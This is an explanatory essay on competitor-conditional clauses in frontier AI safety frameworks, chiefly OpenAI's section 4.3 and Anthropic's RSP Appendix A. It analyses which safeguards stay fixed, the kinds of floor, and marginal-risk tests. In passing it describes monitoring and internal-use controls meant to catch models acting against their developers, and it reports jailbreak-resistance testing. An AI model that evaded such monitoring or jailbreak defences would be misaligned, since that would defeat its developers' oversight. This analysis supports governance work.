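# Core safeguards that stay fixed in competitor-conditional AI safety clauses

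## What a competitor-conditional safety clause is, and why some safeguards might be left out of it

A competitor-conditional clause is a provision in an AI company's safety policy that makes a commitment depend on what other AI companies do. For example, a company might promise to keep a safeguard on its models as long as its rivals keep a comparable one. The companies that write such clauses are frontier developers, which train AI models at or near the highest capability available at the time. Well-known frontier developers include Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

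Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each publish a safety framework, a policy that sets out which model capabilities require which safeguards. Anthropic published the first version of its framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. According to its announcement of the policy's third version (Anthropic, 2026), OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within a few months. The companies adopted these frameworks voluntarily, but California, New York and the European Union have since started to require frontier developers to write and publish frameworks for catastrophic risk.

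Most commitments in these frameworks are already conditional on a model's capabilities rather than on what rivals do. The developer names a capability threshold, a level of ability at which a model becomes dangerous in some specific way, and commits to having certain safeguards in place if a model reaches it. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two such thresholds. A model with High capability could amplify existing pathways to severe harm, and OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before deploying it. A model with Critical capability could open unprecedented pathways to severe harm, and OpenAI must also have safeguards during its development. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (September 2026), Astra was the company's first model to meet the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. Given the right tools and access, Astra can find unknown security flaws and work out how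 to exploit them across many well-protected systems, without a person guiding each step. OpenAI therefore had to put stronger safeguards around it.

It is harder to tell whether other thresholds have been crossed. Anthropic's threshold for automated research is met, roughly, when AI's own contribution doubles the pace of AI progress. On 10 November 2026, Anthropic announced in an amended share prospectus that it had met this threshold, based on what it expected from future models. Zinner (2026) points out in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that Anthropic's documentation for its newest released model, dated one day earlier, placed that model below the threshold. METR, a nonprofit evaluator with access to Anthropic's unpublished data, had found the question close even for older models, concluding in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that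 the models of mid-July had plausibly crossed the threshold already. A developer that struggles to tell whether its own models have crossed a threshold will probably struggle more with a rival's, which matters for any clause triggered by a rival's dangerous release.

### Three families of safeguard

Model weight security means protecting the weights, the file of numbers that makes up a trained model, from theft. Anyone who copies that file can run the model without the developer's restrictions. One protective measure, from Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), is central control over third-party applications and software updates, so that a thief cannot get in through a careless installation.

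Misuse safeguards stop users from getting help with catastrophic harm, such as building biological weapons. Anthropic has blocked multiple accounts whose use of its models could have supported such weapons, according to *Anthropic says it blocked possible attempts to use AI to develop bioweapons* (McPhillips, 2026). Developers also run classifiers, smaller AI systems that screen users' requests and the model's answers.

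Internal-use controls limit and monitor the use of AI models inside the company that built them, including during training. They guard against employees misusing a powerful model and against the model itself behaving in unintended ways. In August 2026, OpenAI announced wider monitoring of its models' chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out on the way to an answer, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*. It cited early signs of what Astra could do and a security incident involving Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The new monitoring has a compute overhead of about 20%, according to Constantin's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026).

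Misuse safeguards and internal-use controls can use the same techniques, especially monitoring, but they differ in where the model is running. The stages in OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* can be used to separate them: sealed-off test environments during research, alignment tests and close monitoring during internal deployment, and protection against misuse once outsiders have access.

### Why a developer might want its commitments to depend on rivals

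An overhead of 20% is substantial, and the company that bears it gets only part of the benefit, because preventing a catastrophe benefits everyone. This is a collective action problem, in which each party would be better off if all of them shared a burden, but each has a reason to leave it to the others.

As a hypothetical example, suppose five developers each run a model that adds 2 percentage points to the yearly chance of a catastrophe with weak safeguards, or half a point with strong ones. If we simply add the risks together, which is neater than reality, the total is 10 points when all five have weak safeguards and 2.5 when all five have strong ones. A developer that strengthens its safeguards alone bears the full burden of doing so but lowers the total only to 8.5.

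On these figures the lone developer still does some good. Anthropic's argument for changing its policy therefore depends on a further claim, which it makes in the introduction to version 3.4. If one developer paused to put safety measures in place while others went on training and deploying without strong ones, Anthropic argues, the world could end up less safe, because the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace and the responsible ones would lose their ability to do safety research. In the invented example, suppose customers and researchers leave the careful company for the other four, and each of the four then adds 2.5 points instead of 2. The total is now 10.5, slightly worse than if nobody had been careful.

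Whether the real world looks like the 8.5 case or the 10.5 case is an empirical question, and Anthropic does not claim to have seen the worse one. It writes that the situation "has not yet arisen" but looks likely enough to prepare for. This is a forecast by a company with a commercial interest in being free to proceed, and it supports a large change in policy. The opening summary of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) describes a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that keep the risk below acceptable levels, in a sentence that does not mention competitors. The third version separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of other companies from a more ambitious set of recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic expects to meet some of those recommendations anyway, but it will not commit to following them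 unilaterally.

OpenAI has described the same bind. In September 2026, *OpenAI is begging for someone to slow the AI race* (Curi, Mills and Fried, 2026) reported the company's appeals for a slowdown. On 30 November, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed shared safety standards in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. According to the summary in *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), they argue that a lab that holds back on its own can lose ground to competitors. They also report that OpenAI paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models, which put it at a competitive disadvantage. Also on 30 November, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reported that Anthropic had stopped the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security work could keep up.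 Developers therefore sometimes hold back without any guarantee that others will, but nobody yet knows how long a company can keep doing so while a rival continues.

One company's safeguard may also spread to its competitors. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), describes a "Race to the Top" in which a company adopts a responsible practice, job candidates choose the company because of it and tell the firms they turned down, and those firms become interested in the practice. His evidence is mostly his own experience of recruiting, though his account fits Anthropic's observation that some other companies introduced bioweapon classifiers resembling its own. To the extent that the effect is real, a safeguard kept by only one developer achieves more than the arithmetic above implies, because the other four do not stay at 2 points.

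Some safeguards are also much harder than others for a developer to adopt alone. In May 2025 Anthropic switched on its ASL-3 protections, which mainly target weapons-related misuse by people with modest resources and theft of the model weights. It reports that it did this unilaterally and at reasonable cost. Anthropic also cites the research organisation RAND, which describes its highest security standard, meant to stop top-priority operations by the most capable state hackers, as "currently not possible" and likely to need help from the national security community. A developer that can readily adopt a safeguard alone has little need of an escape clause for it, which is one reason to leave some safeguards out of a competitor-conditional clause.

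### Marginal risk, the fixed core and two kinds of floor

Another reason is marginal risk, the risk that one developer's action adds to the risk others already create. If a rival offers an equally capable model with no screening for weapons questions, a second company that drops its own screening may add little risk, because people who want that help can already get it from the rival. Anthropic calls it "marginal risk analysis" when a developer defends its own systems by pointing to risks that other systems unavoidably pose. It commits to comparing its safeguards with its competitors' in any Risk Report where it relies partly on such an argument to go ahead despite high industry-wide risk.

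This reasoning does not apply to every safeguard. A rival's lax screening does not obviously make a stolen copy of a company's own model harmless, and it does not stop a model from sabotaging the company using it. Weakening a safeguard adds new risk if the safeguard prevents harm that a rival's carelessness has not already made possible.

A drafter who accepts this will sort safeguards into two groups. The fixed core contains those the developer commits to keeping whatever its competitors do. Relaxable safeguards are those it may weaken once a stated trigger occurs, such as a rival releasing a dangerous model without comparable protection. A safeguard can also be split between the groups if the developer may weaken it only down to some minimum.

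That minimum can take two forms. An absolute floor is a minimum level of protection stated without reference to any rival. A relative floor is a minimum stated by comparison, such as "more protective than the other developer". Take an invented safeguard, resistance to attempts to trick a model into giving forbidden help, and score it from 0 to 100. The developer normally runs at 80. Its rival has released a dangerous model and so set off the clause. How far the developer may now fall depends on the type of floor:

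| Rival's score | Lowest permitted score, absolute floor of 60 | Lowest permitted score, relative floor of one point above the rival |
|---|---|---|
| 75 | 60 | 76 |
| 50 | 60 | 51 |
| 20 | 60 | 21 |
| 0 | 60 | 1 |

The relative floor is stricter than the absolute floor when the rival is fairly careful. The two floors are equal when the rival scores 59. Below that, the relative floor falls with the rival's score until it protects almost nothing, even though the developer can still truthfully say it is the more careful company. A relative floor therefore cannot define a fixed core of safeguards. It also requires the developer to measure another company's safeguards, usually from outside, while an absolute floor requires it to measure only its own. A drafter can use both floors and require whichever is higher.

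Both types exist in practice. Anthropic's promise to maintain or improve on its ASL-3 protections is an absolute floor, since the standard is the company's own past measures. OpenAI's promise to stay "more protective" if it ever adjusts its requirements is a relative floor.

### Two directions of conditionality

A downward clause lets a developer weaken its safeguards when a rival's are weak. Under OpenAI's, if another frontier developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may adjust its own requirements, subject to several conditions. Constantin reported in August 2026 that OpenAI was rewriting the framework, so the wording may change. An upward clause commits a developer to do more when rivals do more. Anthropic has one that commits it to match or exceed the overall standard of competitors with comparably capable models, delaying its own models if it must,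 when it has strong evidence that all of those competitors can show that catastrophic risk is contained.

A competitor-conditional clause can be worded downward ("We will keep this safeguard unless our rivals lack it") or upward ("We will keep this safeguard if our rivals have it"). Both wordings require the same conduct when everybody knows what the rivals are doing, but usually nobody does. Anthropic concedes that in many cases it will not have enough information to tell whether one of its scenarios applies. Without that information, a developer bound by the downward wording has to keep the safeguard until it can show that a rival has dropped it, while a developer bound by the upward wording owes nothing extra until it can show that its rivals have the safeguard.

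How lenient that is depends on what the developer has promised unconditionally. An upward clause with a demanding fixed core may protect the public better than a downward clause with a low floor, but the reverse is just as possible, so the direction of a clause alone does not show how safe the developer will be.

### What a drafter has to decide

Anyone writing a competitor-conditional clause has to decide which safeguards stay fixed whatever competitors do and which may be relaxed once a rival has cut its own, and work out how that division affects the rival's incentives. These decisions affect one another. The developer can no longer threaten to drop a safeguard once it is in the fixed core, so a larger core might make a rival less worried about cutting first. But if a safeguard burdens the developer very little, relaxing it gains almost nothing, so moving it into the core may give up very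 little.

On what to hold fixed, there are four positions a developer could take. They differ in what happens after a rival weakens its safeguards and sets off the clause:

- Everything is conditional. The developer may weaken any of its safeguards in response, including the security of its model weights and the controls on its internal models.
- There is a fixed core with a conditional remainder. The developer keeps the core as it was and may weaken the rest, down to whatever floor it has set.
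- There is a fixed core with upward conditions only. The developer has no permission to go below the core. Its additional commitments apply when rivals' safeguards are strong, so the rival's lapse may release it from those and from nothing else.
- Nothing is conditional. The developer keeps every safeguard it has promised, and it takes on no additional obligation if the rival later improves.

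## Reading existing clauses to find what they hold fixed

Developers seldom list the safeguards they would keep whatever their competitors did. A reader usually has to work the list out from the wording of the framework, including parts of it that have nothing obvious to do with competition. This procedure is enough for most texts:

1. Find the trigger. Which act by a competitor sets off the clause, who decides that it has happened, and what evidence do they need?
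2. Find the safeguards the clause covers. If it applies to safeguards in general and exempts none by name, none is fixed.
3. Find the floor, and check whether it is absolute or relative.
4. Look for a second route by which competitors' conduct could lower the requirement. It may be in the definition of a capability threshold, or in a list of factors that a committee has to weigh.

The verbs also matter, because a company that writes "we will maintain" a safeguard has committed to keeping it, while one that writes "we expect to maintain" it has only predicted that it will. A safeguard is in the fixed core only if the company has committed to keeping it whatever its competitors do.

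### OpenAI's clause on marginal risk

The clearest downward clause is section 4.3 of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025). Its trigger is another frontier developer developing or releasing a system with High or Critical capability without safeguards comparable to OpenAI's. If OpenAI can "rigorously confirm" that this has happened, it may adjust the safeguards it requires of itself, on three conditions:

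- OpenAI assesses that the adjustment does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
- It publicly acknowledges that it is making the adjustment.
- It keeps its safeguards at a level more protective than the other developer's, and shares information to support that claim.

The trigger does not require the competitor to have released anything, so a model that exists only inside another company could count. The confirmation requirement probably narrows the trigger a good deal, since OpenAI would rarely have solid evidence about the safeguards around such a model. But OpenAI does not define "rigorous confirmation," and the clause does not require anyone outside the company to agree that the standard has been met.

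OpenAI may adjust "the level of safeguards that we require in that capability area". The three areas are biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement, which means a model's ability to speed up AI research. A competitor's lapse in one area does not permit OpenAI to adjust safeguards in the other two. The clause exempts no safeguard within the affected area from adjustment.

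The word "safeguards" in section 4.3 probably includes model weight security, which means OpenAI could relax security too. In section 4.4, OpenAI uses the word for both security controls and other safeguards. Security controls are also the only protection OpenAI requires at the High threshold for AI self-improvement, so if section 4.3 left them out, OpenAI would have nothing to adjust at that level. However, section 4.2 refers to "security controls and safeguards" as if they were separate, which leaves some doubt.

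Misuse safeguards and internal-use controls can also be relaxed. For a model with High cybersecurity capability, OpenAI requires security controls, misuse safeguards before external deployment, and safeguards against misalignment (the model acting against its developer's intentions) before large-scale internal deployment. All of these are safeguards "in that capability area", so the clause covers them.

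The restriction to one area gives some accidental protection. Suppose OpenAI has a model that is High in both biology and cybersecurity, and a competitor releases a poorly guarded model that is High only in cybersecurity. OpenAI could lower its cybersecurity requirements, but the biology requirements would still call for security controls at the High standard. Because both sets of requirements apply to the same model weights, OpenAI would have to keep its existing security controls. This protection would disappear if the competitor's model were High and poorly guarded in both areas.

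The clause seems to cover even the strictest rule in the framework. When a model reaches Critical capability, OpenAI is to "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. Section 4.3 mentions Critical systems and lets OpenAI adjust the level of safeguards it requires. A lower level would be easier to specify and meet, so the halt would end sooner.

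### How much protection the three conditions give

The requirement to be more protective than the other developer sets a relative floor, which falls if the competitor's protection falls. The comparison is with "the other AI developer", which most naturally means the one whose conduct triggered the clause. On that reading, if four competitors are careful and a fifth triggers the clause by being reckless, OpenAI need only be more protective than the fifth. The comparison also concerns the overall level of safeguards, so OpenAI could arguably make its security weaker than the competitor's and still meet the requirement if its misuse screening were strong enough.

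It is also hard to measure which company is more protective. In its September post on Astra, OpenAI reported that the model refuses 91.5% of requests on the company's own set of cyber jailbreak tests (attempts to trick a model into giving forbidden help), against 59% for its earlier model GPT-5.6 Sol. Those figures show progress between OpenAI models. To show that Astra is better protected than a competitor's model, OpenAI would need results for both on the same tests. It says it is working with industry partners on a common system for rating jailbreaks, which would help with this one safeguard. Weight security would be harder to compare because companies have good reasons not to publish the details.

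The condition about overall risk could protect more. If OpenAI applied it strictly, it would block any adjustment that created a danger the competitor had not already created, which might protect weight security and internal-use controls without naming them. The best argument for the clause as written is that it uses a test instead of a fixed list, and the test may give the right answer in circumstances that nobody would have foreseen when drafting a list. The weakness is that OpenAI runs the test itself, just after finding a competitive reason to want a particular answer.

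The test also covers only severe harm, which by OpenAI's definition starts at thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or economic losses in the hundreds of billions of dollars. An adjustment would pass the test even if it made a disaster with 300 deaths more likely, as long as it did not affect the chance of anything larger.

### The second route, in section 4.2

Competitors' conduct counts in Section 4.2 as well as Section 4.3. Section 4.2 governs the ordinary decision about whether a model's safeguards are sufficient. The Safety Advisory Group, a group of OpenAI leaders who oversee the framework, makes this assessment and sends its recommendation to the company's leadership. It must base its assessment on the model's capability, the associated risks, the safeguards and their effectiveness, and "the baseline risk from other deployments". To estimate that baseline, the group reviews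 other developers' deployed models that have crossed the thresholds, along with any public evidence of those models' safeguards.

Suppose a competitor deploys a model with High biological capability and weak screening. To adjust its requirements in response under section 4.3, OpenAI would have to rigorously confirm the lapse, announce the adjustment, and stay more protective than the competitor. Under section 4.2, the Safety Advisory Group could take that deployment into account and conclude that somewhat weaker screening on OpenAI's own model was sufficient. None of the three conditions would then apply, because OpenAI would have changed only what it counts as sufficient, not its requirement that safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk.

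The text does not specify whether a raised baseline calls for more caution or less. A committee could reason that OpenAI should be more careful because the world is already in more danger. But section 4.3 describes a raised baseline as limiting how much OpenAI can reduce risk with its own safeguards, and that reasoning will more often favour leniency.

Some of this would become public. OpenAI commits to publishing its reasons for each major deployment, along with information about the safeguards for models beyond the High threshold. It may redact or summarise these disclosures where necessary, for instance to protect intellectual property or safety. Readers of a deployment report can therefore look for mentions of other companies' models in the argument that the safeguards are sufficient.

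Zach Stein-Perlman, who follows AI companies' safety policies closely, made a more basic criticism soon after the framework came out. In *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, he objects that the sections on safeguards generally don't set a level of assurance, so the framework "isn't much of a commitment". The text largely supports him. OpenAI gives examples of safeguards and of ways to test them, but says they are not a definitive checklist. It leaves what counts as sufficient to the Safety Advisory Group's judgement and the leadership's decision. This matters for a competitor-conditional clause because an outsider who doesn't know how high the requirement was to begin with will struggle to tell whether, or how far, OpenAI has lowered it.

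### Whether the clause is still in force

OpenAI wrote in April 2025 that it expected to update the framework before any of its models reached Critical capability. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), dated 7 August, OpenAI said it could not rule out Critical capability in Astra. It paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements. On 18 August, OpenAI wrote that it would "evolve" the framework to bring its newer safeguards together across training and deployment, but it did not provide new text or say what would happen to section 4.3. When it formally designated Astra as Critical on 1 September, the announcement still linked to the April 2025 version.

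On 28 September, OpenAI argued in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning (training by reward), and said it was "working on a framework to codify these practices". No replacement for version 2 seems to have appeared by early December, so section 4.3 still has to be read as OpenAI's current position.

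The Astra episode is also a small test of how OpenAI behaves when its own rules slow its work. OpenAI paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks and held back its largest planned run until 28 August. Some work on Astra continued throughout the episode under stricter controls. In the three posts about Astra from August and September, OpenAI justified going ahead by the strength of its own safeguards and did not argue that a competitor's were weak, so the episode is not an example of OpenAI relying on section 4.3. It does show that the halt on Critical models is less rigid than it sounds, because OpenAI itself sets the standard for ending it.

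OpenAI also has a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it wrote to meet its legal obligations under California's frontier AI law and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. This document has no clause on competitors' safeguards. If the remaining risk from a model exceeds acceptable levels, OpenAI undertakes not to deploy it without further measures that sufficiently minimise the risk. The document also defines the risks it covers much more widely than the *Preparedness Framework* does. It includes a model materially contributing to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage in a single incident, so the hypothetical disaster with 300 deaths would count.

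The governance framework also describes security measures for unreleased model weights: encryption, continuous monitoring, multi-factor authentication, approval by more than one person, and detailed logs. Nothing in the text makes these depend on what other companies do, so they come closer to a fixed core than anything in section 4.3. However, OpenAI presents them as examples of "appropriate" mitigations, and a company could take competitors into account when deciding what is "appropriate" or "acceptable". The two documents together describe OpenAI's practices, but they do not explain what would happen if an adjustment allowed by one conflicted with the other.

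### Anthropic's own plans, row by row

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in version 3.4, has a quite different structure. Its main table has a column of capability thresholds, a column of mitigations that Anthropic plans as a company, and a column of more ambitious recommendations for the whole industry. The middle column, whose plans do not depend on other companies, is where a fixed core would be. Its entries differ a lot in firmness:

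| Capability threshold | What Anthropic undertakes | What it expects but does not guarantee | What it sets as a goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helping people with basic technical training to make known chemical or biological weapons | Maintain or improve on its ASL-3 protections | Continuously meeting the industry-wide standard | |
| Replacing the scarce experts needed to develop novel weapons | Apply protections at least as strong as ASL-3 to more kinds of use; share threat pathways and policy recommendations with policymakers | | |
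| AI systems in high-stakes settings that could carry out sabotage | Report on capabilities, behaviour, monitoring and overall risk | Continuing to meet the industry-wide standard | |
| Automating or dramatically speeding up research | Publish Risk Reports, with external review in some cases | Leading the industry in practices that reduce risk | Ambitious security research; comprehensive logging of AI development; systematic alignment assessments; better internal testing of safeguards |

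The first row has the firmest wording. Anthropic says the specifics of its ASL-3 protections may change, but that it "will maintain equally or more robust measures over time". The protections include several security controls and classifiers at least as robust as its first generation. The commitment has no exception for what competitors do, so on the ordinary reading it is a fixed core with an absolute floor.

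This core is limited, though. Since May 2025, the security part has not covered threats from sophisticated or state-compromised insiders. For novel weapons, Anthropic recommends that the industry adopt security roughly in line with RAND's SL4, the second-highest of five levels, but commits itself only to protections at least as strong as ASL-3.

The third row has no fixed safeguard. Anthropic commits to describing its monitoring of internal AI systems, but not to keeping it. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, describes monitoring of internal use, sandboxes (sealed-off environments) for training and evaluation, reviews of proposed code changes, and classifiers that can block actions in internal deployments. A general rule gives these measures some protection. When a Risk Report describes a mitigation, Anthropic will either keep its practices in line with the description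 or "track and report noteworthy changes and deviations". Anthropic also says it should make a strong attempt to ensure that lasting changes don't significantly increase risk. So it could reduce its internal monitoring without breaking the policy, provided it reported the change and had made that attempt.

The fourth row is the easiest to misread, because the whole list begins with "We will". Most of its items are targets of the kind Anthropic puts in its Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of safety goals, and the policy's introduction says that Roadmap goals "are not hard commitments". Anthropic may revise them. It will strive not to make them less ambitious "simply because we are unable to achieve them", but that does not rule out revising them because a competitor has pulled ahead.

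Reaching a goal does not create a floor either. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) records one success, an automated system for finding jailbreaks. The system had to match or exceed the combined findings of everyone in the company's bug bounty, which pays outsiders for reporting weaknesses. Anthropic compared the system with bounties it ran on its biological weapons classifiers from April to September 2026, judged the goal complete on 6 October, almost three months early, and removed it from the Roadmap on 19 October. The goal was to establish such a method, and its wording does not promise continued testing at that level. A drafter who wants to keep a safeguard that began as a goal has to add a commitment to maintain it once the company reaches the goal.

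Anthropic explains in a footnote that the column summarises commitments from elsewhere in the policy and related documents, and that readers should not take it as indicating separate or additional plans. But the main sections of the policy do not repeat the promise to maintain ASL-3 protections. They contain the softer rule about keeping to the mitigations in a Risk Report or reporting the change, so a lawyer could argue that this rule is the actual commitment. That would be a strained reading of "we will maintain", but Anthropic could remove the doubt by putting the promise in its own numbered section.

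### What Anthropic owes when its competitors are careful, and when they are not

Appendix A of the policy contains the commitments that depend on competitors. Two of its three scenarios concern "highly capable" models, meaning models that Anthropic concludes have crossed its threshold for automated AI research.

In one scenario, Anthropic has such a model or will imminently develop one, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon do the same. It must then require a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, and delay development and deployment as needed, until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. A competitor can therefore end this commitment by catching up, regardless of how good its own safeguards are.

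The upward clause applies only if *all* competitors that have highly capable models, or soon will, can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained. Suppose there are three such competitors. If all three can make the case, Anthropic must at least match them, and delay its own models until it does. If only two can, the commitment doesn't apply, and Anthropic has no duty under it to match even those two.

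In the remaining scenario, a competitor has a risk mitigation that is significantly better than Anthropic's equivalent, and Anthropic could adopt it at comparable or lower cost. Anthropic will then make "a significant effort" to match it, but need not delay a model while it catches up. This scenario does not depend on highly capable models, and one careful competitor is enough to trigger it.

These scenarios leave out what may well be the most likely situation, in which Anthropic has no clear lead and at least one competitor is careless. Appendix A then requires at most that Anthropic try to copy a better safeguard. The fixed core from the main table and the reporting duties still apply, and anything beyond them is up to Anthropic. The company writes that it "would strongly consider pausing" in cases outside the three scenarios, but nobody can hold it to that. Eadicicco reported that it decided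 in November to stop the general release of new advanced models, which suggests that the statement was sincere.

The appendix became relevant in practice in November 2026, when Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold for automated research, based on the models it expected to build. The first scenario covers models that Anthropic "will imminently develop", so it could apply before a highly capable model exists. Nine days after the announcement, *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026), on the Swedish technology site Techkoll, relayed a *Financial Times* report that Anthropic had activated part of the policy. Presumably this was the part that applies above that threshold.

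According to Techkoll, Max Tegmark and the Future of Life Institute, the campaign group he chairs, criticised Anthropic for racing towards AI that can build itself. Anthropic's policy gives this criticism some support. Crossing the threshold calls for more logging, assessment and reporting, but Anthropic has to delay development only if one of the first two scenarios in Appendix A applies. OpenAI's framework calls for a halt if a model can fully automate AI research, until suitable safeguards have been specified. Anthropic would presumably answer with its argument for the whole policy, that pausing alone could leave the world less safe. That is a reason to accept the feature Tegmark objects to, but it doesn't show that the policy lacks it.

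### Marginal risk in Anthropic's policy, and the older provision

Anthropic's policy also allows a marginal-risk argument for going ahead when risk across the industry is high. To use it, Anthropic must compare itself with its competitors and explain how the comparison affected its assessment, what the benefits of continuing are, and what it has done to raise public awareness and encourage regulation.

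If the argument plays "a major role" in the decision, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of implementing the policy, cannot approve the Risk Report alone. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that oversees the company's public mission, must also explicitly approve it. This safeguards against a hurried decision, and OpenAI's section 4.3 has no equivalent. But the policy sets no test for when a role becomes major, and the people who draft and approve ordinary Risk Reports are likely to be the first to judge.

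The extra approval is a procedural protection. It sets no minimum level of safety, so a board and trust that agreed with the marginal-risk argument could approve a high level of risk. Competitors' conduct may help Anthropic justify developing a more dangerous model, but that model would still need the fixed core of ASL-3 protections, because nothing in the text lets Anthropic use the argument to drop below them.

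Anthropic's security recommendations also depend on competitors, but in the opposite direction from OpenAI's clause. Anthropic suggests that companies calibrate their security to the strongest plausible attackers who are not bound by a credible industry-wide safety regime. Companies inside such a regime would not need to treat one another as threats to their model weights. On this view, a developer needs more security when its competitors are poorly governed, so a clause that let it weaken its security because a competitor was reckless would be a mistake.

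Version 2 of the policy had a provision for lowering safeguards that was much closer to OpenAI's. It appeared in a footnote and qualified the apparently unconditional promise in the opening summary. Anthropic might lower its required safeguards if another developer passed a capability threshold, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards and in a way that posed a serious risk to the world. The stated justification was that Anthropic would then add little to the risk. If it lowered its safeguards, Anthropic would acknowledge the overall risk from AI, including from its own systems, and invest significantly in persuading the US government to act.

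That provision covered both security and misuse safeguards, because version 2 required both. It set no minimum, not even a relative one. OpenAI's clause is stricter on this point and on the evidence it requires. In version 3, Anthropic dropped its general commitment to keep risk from its own models at acceptable levels, which was the larger promise, but it also replaced safeguards that could all be relaxed with a small set that can't be. The policy became weaker overall, though more of it now stays fixed when a competitor behaves badly.

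### Google DeepMind, Meta and the baseline inside a threshold

The February 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework has a shorter and broader condition than either of these. Google DeepMind argues that some mitigations lose much of their value to society unless all developers of comparably dangerous models apply them. It therefore presents these mitigations as recommendations for the whole industry, and says that its own adoption of the framework's protocols may depend on whether other organisations adopt similar ones.

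Google DeepMind's condition is triggered when other companies fail to adopt the protocols, but it doesn't specify how many companies or which ones. It covers the framework's protocols in general, with no exceptions or minimum requirements, so read literally it leaves nothing fixed. It also affects whether Google DeepMind adopts a protocol in the first place, whereas section 4.3 of OpenAI's framework is about weakening a requirement already in force. Google DeepMind may have meant the condition only for mitigations whose value depends on everyone applying them, which would be a sensible basis for sorting safeguards, but the wording is not limited to those. The company has since revised the framework, so anyone relying on the condition should check it against the current version.

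Meta's Frontier AI Framework, also from February 2025, has no comparable clause about competitors' safeguards, but its top risk threshold can still depend on what competitors release. Meta reserves its highest risk level for models that would "uniquely enable" one of the catastrophic scenarios it lists. If a competitor has already released a model that enables the same scenario, it becomes harder to argue that Meta's model does so uniquely. Meta's model could then fall below the level at which the strictest safeguards apply, even though Meta had not relaxed any of them.

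OpenAI and Anthropic partly close this route by fixing the baseline for comparison. For biological and chemical weapons, OpenAI measures the help a model gives novices against the tools available in 2021. For novel weapons, Anthropic's threshold compares its models with a world that has access only to the best AI models of 2023. A competitor's release in 2026 changes neither baseline, so it cannot make a new OpenAI or Anthropic model look less dangerous by comparison. A fixed baseline takes very little effort to write, and a drafter who wants a fixed core should include one, because a safeguard that applies only above a threshold can be weakened if the threshold moves.

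### The clauses compared

| Provision | Trigger | What competitors' conduct can change | Floor | What stays fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, section 4.3 | A competitor develops or releases a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards, and OpenAI confirms it | The level of any safeguard in that capability area | Relative: more protective than the competitor | No named safeguard; OpenAI must acknowledge the change and support its comparison |
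| OpenAI, section 4.2 | Other developers have deployed models above the thresholds | What counts as sufficient protection | None beyond "sufficiently minimize" | No named safeguard |
| Anthropic, version 3.4, Appendix A | Anthropic leads; or all relevant competitors are careful; or one has a better mitigation | Additional duties, including delay in the first two cases | Absolute: ASL-3 protections, from the main table | ASL-3 protections and reporting duties |
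| Anthropic, version 3.4, marginal risk | Industry-wide risk is high and Anthropic relies partly on its small contribution | Whether Anthropic can justify going ahead | Absolute: ASL-3 protections, from the main table | ASL-3 protections and disclosure; board and trust approval if the argument plays a major role |
| Anthropic, version 2 | Another developer passes or nears a threshold without equivalent safeguards, posing a serious risk | All required safeguards, including security | None | No named safeguard; Anthropic must acknowledge the risk and press for regulation |
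| Google DeepMind, February 2025 | Other organisations do not adopt similar protocols | Adoption of the framework's protocols | None | No named safeguard |

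## Testing whether a rival's weak safeguards make one's own redundant

None of these clauses gives a method for determining whether a rival's lapse has made a particular safeguard pointless. OpenAI's clause comes closest, requiring that an adjustment not meaningfully raise overall risk, but OpenAI does not explain how it would assess this. Assessing each safeguard separately is worthwhile because a rival's carelessness can make one almost useless and leave another almost as valuable as before.

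A simple test is to ask how much protection the safeguard still gives once the rival has dropped its own:

*Added risk = probability of harm if the developer relaxes the safeguard − probability of harm if it keeps the safeguard*

If the result is close to zero, the safeguard is redundant. If it is close to what it would be with a careful rival, the rival's weak safeguards give the developer no safety reason to relax its own.

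The test subtracts the risk with the developer's safeguard in place from the risk without it, and the rival's conduct has to be the same in both. Suppose a rival's reckless release raises the yearly chance of a catastrophe from 1% to 3%. That increase happens whether or not the developer relaxes its own safeguard, so it cancels out, however trivial the safeguard may look beside it. The subtraction also leaves out any reaction by the rival to the developer's decision, which is a question about deterrence and is easier to answer separately.

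### When attackers can choose between models

The argument for relaxing safeguards is strongest when attackers can substitute one model for another. Suppose attackers make 100 attempts a year to build a weapon and always use the best model available to them. Each attempt has a 3% chance of success with the developer's model if screening is off, a 2% chance with the rival's unscreened model, and no chance without a model. Assume too that the developer's screening works perfectly when it is on.

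If the developer keeps its screening, the attackers use the rival's model, with 2 expected successes. If the developer drops its screening, they switch to the developer's better model, with 3 expected successes. Dropping the screening therefore adds 1 expected success. It would add 3 if the rival's model were closed to attackers, so the rival's lapse has removed two-thirds of the screening's value.

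The remaining third may still matter a great deal, because a marginal risk can be large. If each success killed 1,000 people, relaxing the safeguard would add 1,000 expected deaths a year.

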